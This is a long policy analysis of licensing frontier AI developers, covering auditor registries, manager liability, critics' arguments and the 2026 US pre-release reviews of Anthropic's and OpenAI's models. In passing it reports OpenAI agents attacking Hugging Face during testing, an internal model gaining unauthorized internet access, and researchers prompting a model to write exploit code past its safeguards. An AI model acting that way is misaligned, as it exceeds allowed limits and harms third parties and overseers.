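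Automation may weaken the proposal further, because laboratories are giving more of their research to their own models, which leaves fewer decisions for licensed people to make. A law could hold an engineer responsible for the work of AI agents, in a role like that of a senior reactor operator, who directs other operators. But if the agents made thousands of changes a day, the engineer's approval would soon become a formality.

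Licensing would also give existing engineers some control over who could compete with them. Sharma acknowledges the danger of anticompetitive practices and recommends ways to limit it. The danger is greatest when the exam is weak, because a vague standard makes it easy to exclude outsiders without making anyone safer.

### California's registry of AI auditors

California has started with the people who check AI systems rather than those who build them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which will create a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. He also signed SB 813, which covers how outside verification organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

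The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version of the bill, in which auditors would enroll through the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when conducting audits under state law. A later draft, which BillTrack50 summarizes, called for a signed certification and a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. It would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it.

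Enrollment would amount to a license if an audit counted only when an enrolled auditor carried it out and the state could remove auditors for misconduct. Auditing is a reasonable place to try licensing individuals. An auditor doesn't control the system and can't switch it off, but the same is largely true of the airline maintenance inspectors who need a personal certificate. An examiner could also give a candidate a flawed test report and see whether the candidate found the flaws.

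Many auditors will be firms, so a signed certification could matter more than the registry if it names a person responsible for the result. The 12-month rule would remove the incentive of an immediate job, but the prospect of another contract could still influence auditors. Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Two months later, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors wrote that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

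### Making named managers answer for their decisions

The executive who approves a release has more power to prevent a disaster than most engineers, but there is no obvious exam for the job. A law can still penalize executives personally. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would also prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards were in place.

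Criminal penalties don't require anyone to pass an exam or wait for permission to start work. They strongly deter people from deliberately disabling a safeguard, but are less useful against an executive who never asks whether the safeguards work. They could also fall on the employee who carried out a deployment rather than the manager who insisted on it, unless the law made clear who was responsible.

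British banking has a system closer to licensing. Since 2016 a bank has needed regulators' approval to appoint someone to certain senior positions, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The United States requires airlines to have qualified managers in named posts, but the British banking system makes it easier to connect a failure to a particular person.

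A similar rule for AI laboratories could cover the heads of safety, security and release. It would affect only a few people at each company. It would not need a settled body of technical knowledge, because the regulator could ask what the manager knew, who had raised concerns and what the manager did about them. The rule would depend heavily on the regulator's willingness to punish powerful people. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but they let him keep his job.

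## The case against licensing

Most opponents of licensing think frontier AI needs some rules, but they argue that a license would protect the companies that already lead, regulate the wrong thing, or fail to restrain the people who most need restraining. Some of these arguments date from 2023, and later events have weakened some and strengthened others.

### Whether a government could enforce it

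Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would be hard to enforce. A malicious developer can ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to monitor data centers for unlicensed training. That gets harder as a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over 60 days. They argued that catching runs that small would take draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation, and they thought licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

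The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months", because of open-weight models and widespread API access. A regulator could restrict API access, though not weights already published, so the gap is short partly because no law restricts that access.

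Koonin (2026) challenges the comparison between laboratories and banks in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper. Banks tolerate supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but a laboratory that found its supervisors intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights. Koonin also thinks that rules that slow only Western laboratories would let less accountable developers take the lead.

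The best reply is that matching old models has become cheaper, but building the leading ones has not. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company with commitments on that scale can't easily move or hide. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and opposes an approval process, says Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" at the frontier (post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). If he is even roughly right, a regulator could find the companies it needs to license without monitoring every data center.

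Licensing could not keep an AI capability rare for long. It is therefore easier to defend as a way to prevent accidents at the leading laboratories than as a way to keep dangerous models from everyone else. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licenses can make an accident in Ohio less likely, even though the commission has no authority over reactors abroad.

### Competition and capture

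Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he writes that besides preventing interference, broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. He says the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed, while the licenses continued to keep competitors out. He expects an AI license to become a similar "golden ticket".

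Compliance costs could concentrate the industry even if the regulator were incorruptible. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market is $1.141 billion. A large company can bear costs like that more easily than a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration also creates safety problems. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, and a job applicant whom the model underrates may be rejected by every employer that uses it.

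The laboratories' requests for binding rules have made opponents more suspicious. In September 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. The newsletter compares this to large Chicago meatpackers' support for federal inspection, whose costs fell harder on their smaller competitors. Sacks told Altman and Amodei that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that making regulation a condition of doing so would look like "blackmail".

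The laboratories mostly no longer want licensing, though. Altman has dropped the idea, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a frontier developer's June 2026 blueprint would instead write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then preempt the states. A large company might gain more from a mild national law that blocks stricter state ones than from a license. Capture is therefore a reason to distrust any rule the industry helps to write, including the disclosure rules that many opponents of licensing prefer.

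The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carrier, or major national airline, in 40 years. But the board controlled routes and fares, while the FAA handled safety. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it opened the market to new companies and kept the FAA's safety certificates, and new airlines soon appeared. The economic license had kept them out, so an AI regulator should ask whether a laboratory is safe and never whether the market needs another one.

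Congress could also exempt smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter acknowledges that this spares the "garage lab", but warns that a shortage of verifiers could have the same effect as a ban. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, review the market for verifiers every year.

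Any exemption that protects new competitors also carries some risk that one of them will build something dangerous. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a license for dominant online platforms, including those offering generative AI. Guha and colleagues object that a company can build a transformative system before it has many users, noting that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. Spending is a better trigger for licensing than popularity, but exempting companies that spend less would still carry some risk.

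Guha and colleagues find mixed evidence on licensing individuals. Some studies found that quality improved when states began licensing health occupations, but tightening the requirements further seems to bring diminishing returns. By one account, licensing, together with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in medicine and plumbing. A license for AI engineers could preserve the field's lack of diversity even without racist intent.

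### Whether an agency could run it

Wheeler wants a new AI agency that does not issue licenses. Guha and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could do its job. A crash test works because it resembles crashes on real roads. A regulator cannot easily choose a representative test for a general-purpose model, which is "taskless" in that its developers don't know everything people will use it for. Frequent updates also make it hard to decide what counts as a new model.

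A licensing agency would need enough experts to write criteria, judge applications and catch violators. Bank, drug and transport regulators already know how AI could cause harm in their industries, and a single AI agency might duplicate that knowledge or lack it. If small models kept catching up with large ones, the number of applications could also overwhelm the staff.

The Food and Drug Administration already authorizes medical devices that use AI, but frontier models would be much harder to license. The agency had authorized 950 such devices by August 2024, 221 of them in 2023. It has begun to let manufacturers describe certain future updates in their original application so that they need not apply again for each one, though such a plan does not cover a change to a new group of patients. A device that reads chest scans has a defined purpose and known kinds of error, whereas the same frontier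 model may both write software and give medical advice.

Much of this argues against approving models and has less force against licensing laboratories. An inspector can check who can copy a model's weights without knowing every use of the model. The lack of technical standards is a problem for both kinds of license and for the alternatives. Guha and colleagues find that disclosure and audits also need expert staff and agreed criteria. They suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision, before any licensing regime begins. That would be a sensible way to find out what an agency can manage.

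### Open-weight models

Many licensing proposals would require laboratories to be able to monitor and withdraw their models, which they cannot do once they have published the weights. A licensing law could therefore ban open-weight release of the most capable models without mentioning it.

Opponents think this would be a serious loss. Wheeler values open models because they let small companies compete with the largest ones. Guha and colleagues note that openness has helped researchers find and fix security flaws in other software, and that licensing might make it harder for users to expose a model's faults.

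Wheeler also thinks open models would make the license ineffective. While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He argues that open models would make "pirate AI" similarly easy, and admits that people could use it to do harm. Klyman and Piliero note in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

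A legislature could exempt open models below the frontier, so that only the most capable ones would need permission to be published. That would protect most open development, but within months an exempt model might match the capability that had justified restricting the frontier model. The government would then have to extend the restrictions to ever smaller models or accept the risk. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects open models on consumer hardware to pose frontier risks eventually if nobody intervenes. He foresees a clash between security officials who find this intolerable and people who find the likely restrictions almost as bad.

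Supporters of licensing have a weaker answer to this objection than to any other. A license can delay the release of dangerous open weights, but the delay helps only if someone uses it to fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or otherwise prepare.

### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. Because a language model produces text, and many safety tests judge that text, opponents can argue that a license to release a model is a license to publish. Mark and Scher, who support restrictions on dangerous AI, also report the objections that a model's function may be impossible to separate from its expression, and that training it to pass a safety test may also shift its political slant, even if the test has nothing to do with politics.

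Some argue that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read as an argument. They rely partly on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, in which the courts treated human-readable source code as speech but did not extend that protection to the machine-readable version. The case binds no court today, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

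Even if models are protected, Mark and Scher think a license could survive with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A court might not insist on these if it found the rules neutral about content. But a test for bioweapon instructions probably isn't neutral, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher would point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proving that an attack was imminent.

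The fourth safeguard causes more trouble for licensing than *Certified Safe* acknowledges. The paper puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, but a court that applied all four safeguards might move it to the government. Anthropic's draft bill, which already puts the burden there, would then be easier to defend in court than FAA-style approval. Conditions on how a laboratory guards its weights or supervises its agents should be easier still to defend, because they concern conduct and have little to do with what anyone may publish.

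### Regulating uses instead

IBM's Christina Montgomery told the Senate in 2023 that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan summarize this position as leaving developers free to experiment without "burdensome licensing regimes". Existing agencies can then apply the law where AI might harm someone, for example when a lender uses it to assess a mortgage application.

Guha and colleagues use the example of bioweapons to argue that regulating AI models can fail to address the danger. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots suggested potential pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. The exercise helped prompt calls for AI licensing, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. They add that an attacker would need a laboratory and materials, and that controls on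 those might do more good. They also note that Craig Venter's work on synthetic genomes raised similar fears of amateur bioterrorism in 2010, which had not come true by the time they wrote.

RUSI, a British defense think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that attention to frontier models may distract from basic cybersecurity measures such as authentication and protection against phishing.

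These are good reasons to protect DNA suppliers and computer networks whatever happens to AI models. But the Wikipedia comparison is now weaker evidence about the models themselves, because it concerns the chatbots of 2023. The use-based argument also assumes that harm begins when a customer uses a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. No customer had chosen that use, and no bank or drug regulator was responsible for preventing it.

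In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) says an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws within each industry. But incidents like these have led him to favor concrete security requirements for frontier training, and he cites an internal OpenAI model that got limited internet access in September through a network misconfiguration. He would also support mandatory reports of serious incidents involving internal models, which, like the security requirements, would not be part of a use-based law.

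### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Other critics reject comparing AI with nuclear technology altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. It has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that governments can keep from others, and smuggling has already weakened controls on advanced chips. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

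Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear programs have a fairly clear line between civil and military work. A power plant can run without producing bomb-grade material, but an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist design a poison. The AI industry is also mostly private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They do see one useful similarity, since both technologies depend on physical inputs, and few countries make the chips that advanced AI needs.

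Koonin ranks technologies by how easily an inspector can detect them. Nuclear weapons need large plants and special materials. Biological weapons are harder to spot, but leave some traces, such as orders for DNA or an unexplained vaccination campaign. He places AI last because training a dangerous model looks like any other large computing job from the outside.

These objections are strong against an international inspectorate modeled on the one for nuclear weapons, but much weaker against the domestic licensing of power plants, which Hatz's review treats as a separate problem. The NRC licenses known companies that want to sell electricity legally, and doesn't have to hunt for secret reactors. An AI regulator would also deal mostly with known companies, which want to sell access to their models.

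Critics of the nuclear comparison don't necessarily reject licensing. AI Frontiers suggests two better models: the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before sale, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that countries use when they license pilots and certify aircraft. Klyman and Piliero want governments to consider requiring risk assessments in secure facilities before companies deploy advanced systems. Koonin opposes licensing more consistently, because he thinks AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for any safety test to work as a condition of release.

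### What opponents would do instead

Sacks would rely heavily on liability. He argues that laboratories already face enormous claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and he objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Lorica is less confident, because it may be hard to tell after an accident whether the model's developer or its deployer was at fault, and insurers have little history from which to price the risk. Common Dreams replies that compensation only works for harms that someone can pay for afterwards. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest disasters.

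Liability can work alongside a license if Congress writes the law carefully. Sacks's concern is legitimate, because federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. The owner of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, needs both a license and insurance, under a law that also caps the industry's total liability. An AI statute could say that holding a license is no defense in court.

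Koonin prefers disclosure to licensing. He would require frontier laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show those records to a government body in confidence. He also sees merit in letting that body require changes before a problem becomes a crisis. These measures are compatible with licensing and close to it, since a laboratory would have to obey the government about how it runs its models, though it would not need permission to start.

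Wheeler would set standards for the effects of AI. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference even though the FCC had no say in its design. Such standards could apply to small developers as well as large ones, and could supply some of the criteria a licensing agency would need. Lorica would add independent testing like that of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests how products fail.

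Narayanan and Kapoor mainly advocate resilience, meaning that society prepares for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on keeping them scarce. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make things worse. Resilience would include stronger defenses for power grids and hospitals, and wider screening of DNA orders. Licensing is compatible with all of these measures, and its supporters need them as much as its opponents do, because no license will stop people from using a model that someone else has already published.

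## Pre-release review in the United States in 2026

Opponents of licensing doubted that a government could enforce rules on frontier models or judge the models competently. The Trump administration's actions in June 2026 partly tested both doubts. Within four weeks, the administration ordered a voluntary review of new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw one already on sale, and persuaded OpenAI to release another only to customers whose names officials had seen. No law required approval before release, but this is the closest the United States has come to trying it.

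### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI at an event with technology executives in May. He canceled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that this would delay their products, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports.

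Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defense of computer networks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

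The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would use it next. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after that.

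The order lacks the mandatory testing and the veto that approval regulation requires. Developers don't have to take part, and the order doesn't specify what happens if a model does badly. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reviewed unless its cyber capabilities also met the threshold.

One clause of the order provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not ban licensing, because it limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials made the voluntary review compulsory in practice.

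The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and did not make clear who would pay for the work. It also warned that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to join. The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. By then the administration had restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

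### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave selected cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

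At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without an "individually-validated license" from his department. The requirement applied wherever they lived, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and left the requirement in force until further notice. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

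Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets his department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely without receiving a copy, and the export regulations do not control remote access. Anthropic complied while disputing the decision, and the department lifted the controls 18 days later, which left the legal question open.

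The reason for the order was also unclear at first. Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details. The company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the government took a model off the market for capabilities that customers could easily get elsewhere.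 The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

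Amodei had called for an FAA-style regulator that same month, and Anthropic's statement of 12 June repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But the company wanted Congress to establish the process by statute and decisions to rest on technical facts.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government partly relented on Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the release went to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI described this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had limited the release at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which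 OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback.

The concerns came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026). Both are White House offices that advise the president, and neither licenses products. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and mentioned no legal order. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

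OpenAI had tested the model against its own published safety policy. Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the policy's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Outsiders could not compare the model with the government's threshold, because that threshold was classified and perhaps unfinished.

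The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light", but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

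### Whether this was licensing

Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement on Anthropic, at least for foreign users, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a stark contradiction. The letter did contradict the impression the order gave, but the disclaimer covered only Section 3, and Lutnick used a different law.

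The White House official's account is more accurate for OpenAI, which could lawfully have ignored the request. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had lost its two best models in one evening. OpenAI had good reason to think a refusal might bring a similar letter, so the request probably worked much like a license requirement.

Dean Ball predicted something like this when Trump signed the order. Ball, who wrote the earlier paper on entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, had advised the Trump White House and helped write its AI Action Plan. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing regime. He wrote it in late June, after announcing that he would join OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures. According to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), he was due to start on 6 July.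 Ball said the essay did not represent OpenAI's views, but his future employer stood to gain from fewer restrictions.

He complained mainly that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, including the officials who granted it. He thought they would therefore refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, and he doubted that they could write a good one soon. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and CAISI's remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring.

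Ball thinks delay is unusually expensive for AI laboratories because they earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Investors in data centers have assumed that US companies can sell AI services around the world, and he warned that they might panic if the government allowed only a hundred or so customers. He thinks delay could even make models less safe, because laboratories learn how well their safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use the models. He also worried that restricting access would concentrate AI in the hands of the government and a few large companies.

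Ball thinks the risks are real and criticizes officials and their allies for having dismissed them. He agrees that the government had to act. According to SmarterX, he proposes regulating the laboratories rather than each model, with government-certified auditors checking whether a laboratory follows its own published safety framework.

Events soon contradicted one part of his argument, that officials would keep refusing releases until they had a standard. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by 9 July. CAISI also managed to test both companies' safeguards or models. But the quick releases support his complaint that the requirements were unknown, because the government never published a standard that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. The next laboratory could learn little from the decision except that it helps to be on good terms with the Commerce Department.

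### What NRC and FAA applicants can rely on

A company that wants to run an airline or a reactor can read the requirements before it spends any money, and can find out who will decide and what evidence they will expect. Meeting the requirements may be slow or expensive, but the company can plan for them. Anthropic could not have planned for the letter of 12 June, especially if officials had approved the release beforehand.

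In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. This seems a lesser problem than the secrecy. The NRC also writes and applies its own rules, but it publishes them and lets the public comment on most of them in draft. The federation's stronger criticism is that the government had set no criteria for the title of "trusted partner", which gives a company early access to the most capable models. A hospital or bank that failed to get the title would not know what to change.

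Keeping some of the testing secret makes sense, because a laboratory could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and detailed results might help attackers. The NRC handles a similar problem in its security rules by publishing a general description of the kinds of attack a nuclear plant must be able to resist and withholding the details. An AI regulator could likewise publish the capabilities it tests for, the deadline for a decision and the grounds for refusal, while keeping the test questions classified.

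A right of appeal would also have helped. A pilot whose certificate the FAA revokes can take the case to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to court. Anthropic had to negotiate with the same department that imposed the restriction. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from most of the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

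These protections matter most when the government has a reason to dislike the applicant. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the letter of 12 June, and the administration also held back an OpenAI model, despite having better relations with that company. But it threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request, as it did with OpenAI. Because the government had published no criteria, nobody outside it could tell whether the difference was due to the models or to the dispute.

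The episode is poor evidence against approval by a properly established agency, because officials were improvising before their own framework was ready. It is also poor evidence that approval makes anyone safer, because it lasted about four weeks, involved two companies and concerned only cyberattacks, and nobody knows what would have happened if the government had not intervened.

The episode shows that enforcement can be fast. One government letter took a leading model offline the same evening, which weakens the claim that governments cannot control frontier laboratories. But the letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the model's weights, and it had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which had the same capability that had alarmed the government.

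### An industry reviewer and the White House accord

One plan that followed would create an industry-funded body to review new models within 30 days. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis has made a similar proposal. Such a body could pay enough to recruit people from the laboratories, which would help with the shortage of experts that Ball describes.

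FINRA also has most of what the June process lacked. It publishes its rules, and brokers can appeal its disciplinary decisions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it and must approve most of its rule changes, and then to a federal court. The main danger is that FINRA's members pay for it, much as Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. The Federation of American Scientists would avoid this problem by giving the assessments to research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and leaving the final decision to federal agencies.

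FINRA's authority comes from the law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it found that FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising too much government power. A private AI reviewer that could block a model on its own might face the same objection, so Congress would probably have to let a federal agency review its decisions before they took effect.

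On 29 September, six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is much weaker than FINRA's oversight of brokers because no court can enforce it. A laboratory that disliked an auditor's findings could release its model anyway, whereas a broker that ignores FINRA can lose the right to do business.

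## What the certified object would be

When Claude Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July 2026, after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic had changed a filter but not the model's weights. An outside benchmark company worked out within a day that the weights were the same, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog. If the government had been issuing certificates, it would have had to decide whether "Fable 5" meant the weights, the filter or the two together. Regulators of airplanes and reactors face a similar choice, and they certify several objects separately.

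### Designs, factories and individual machines

The type, production and airworthiness certificates for an airline's jet each cover a different object. The type certificate covers the "type design", which the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines mainly as the drawings and specifications that fix the airplane's configuration, along with the materials, dimensions and processes that determine its strength. The certificate also includes operating limitations, such as maximum weights and speeds. After showing that a test airplane complies with the rules, the manufacturer may not change it before the FAA tests it, unless the FAA agrees. An airplane with a new type of turbine engine must then fly for at least 300 hours, and most others for at least 150.

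For the production certificate, the FAA approves the factory's quality system. Without that check, the five-hundredth airplane might have a weaker wing than the one the test pilots flew.

To get an airworthiness certificate, each airplane must match its approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. Two jets from the same production line can be very different after ten years if one has corroded or a mechanic has repaired it badly.

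Because every airplane belongs to a named type, the FAA can also act on a fault it discovers later. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people. The FAA responded in 2001 by giving holders of type certificates for most large jets 18 months to review the jets' fuel tanks for anything that might ignite the vapor. The order also applied to companies with certificates for modifications to the tanks, so it covered airplanes that no longer matched the original drawings.

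In nuclear power, the main division is between a standard design and a plant on a particular site. A certified design assumes a range of site conditions, including earthquake strength and flood height. A power company using the design must show that its site falls within that range. The company's license then covers what the vendor could not settle in advance, such as the local evacuation plan. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must find that the finished plant meets the acceptance criteria in its license. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia share one certified design, Westinghouse's AP1000, but each has its own license.

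### Five candidates in AI

Drug regulators approve a molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the law helped make the molecule identifiable by creating categories such as "Investigational New Drug". Congress could also define a certifiable object for AI, but it would have at least five candidates to choose from.

The training recipe, meaning the data, algorithms and settings, most resembles an airplane's drawings, but an engineer cannot read a model's behavior from the recipe the way they can read a wing's shape from the drawings. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Two runs of the same recipe can also produce different weights if they start from different random numbers. The recipe therefore belongs in an inspection of the laboratory's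 methods, and certifying it would provide little information about the finished model.

The weights are a much more definite object, since a regulator can identify the exact file. But customers use a deployed system, and the laboratory can change that system's instructions, filters or tools in an afternoon.

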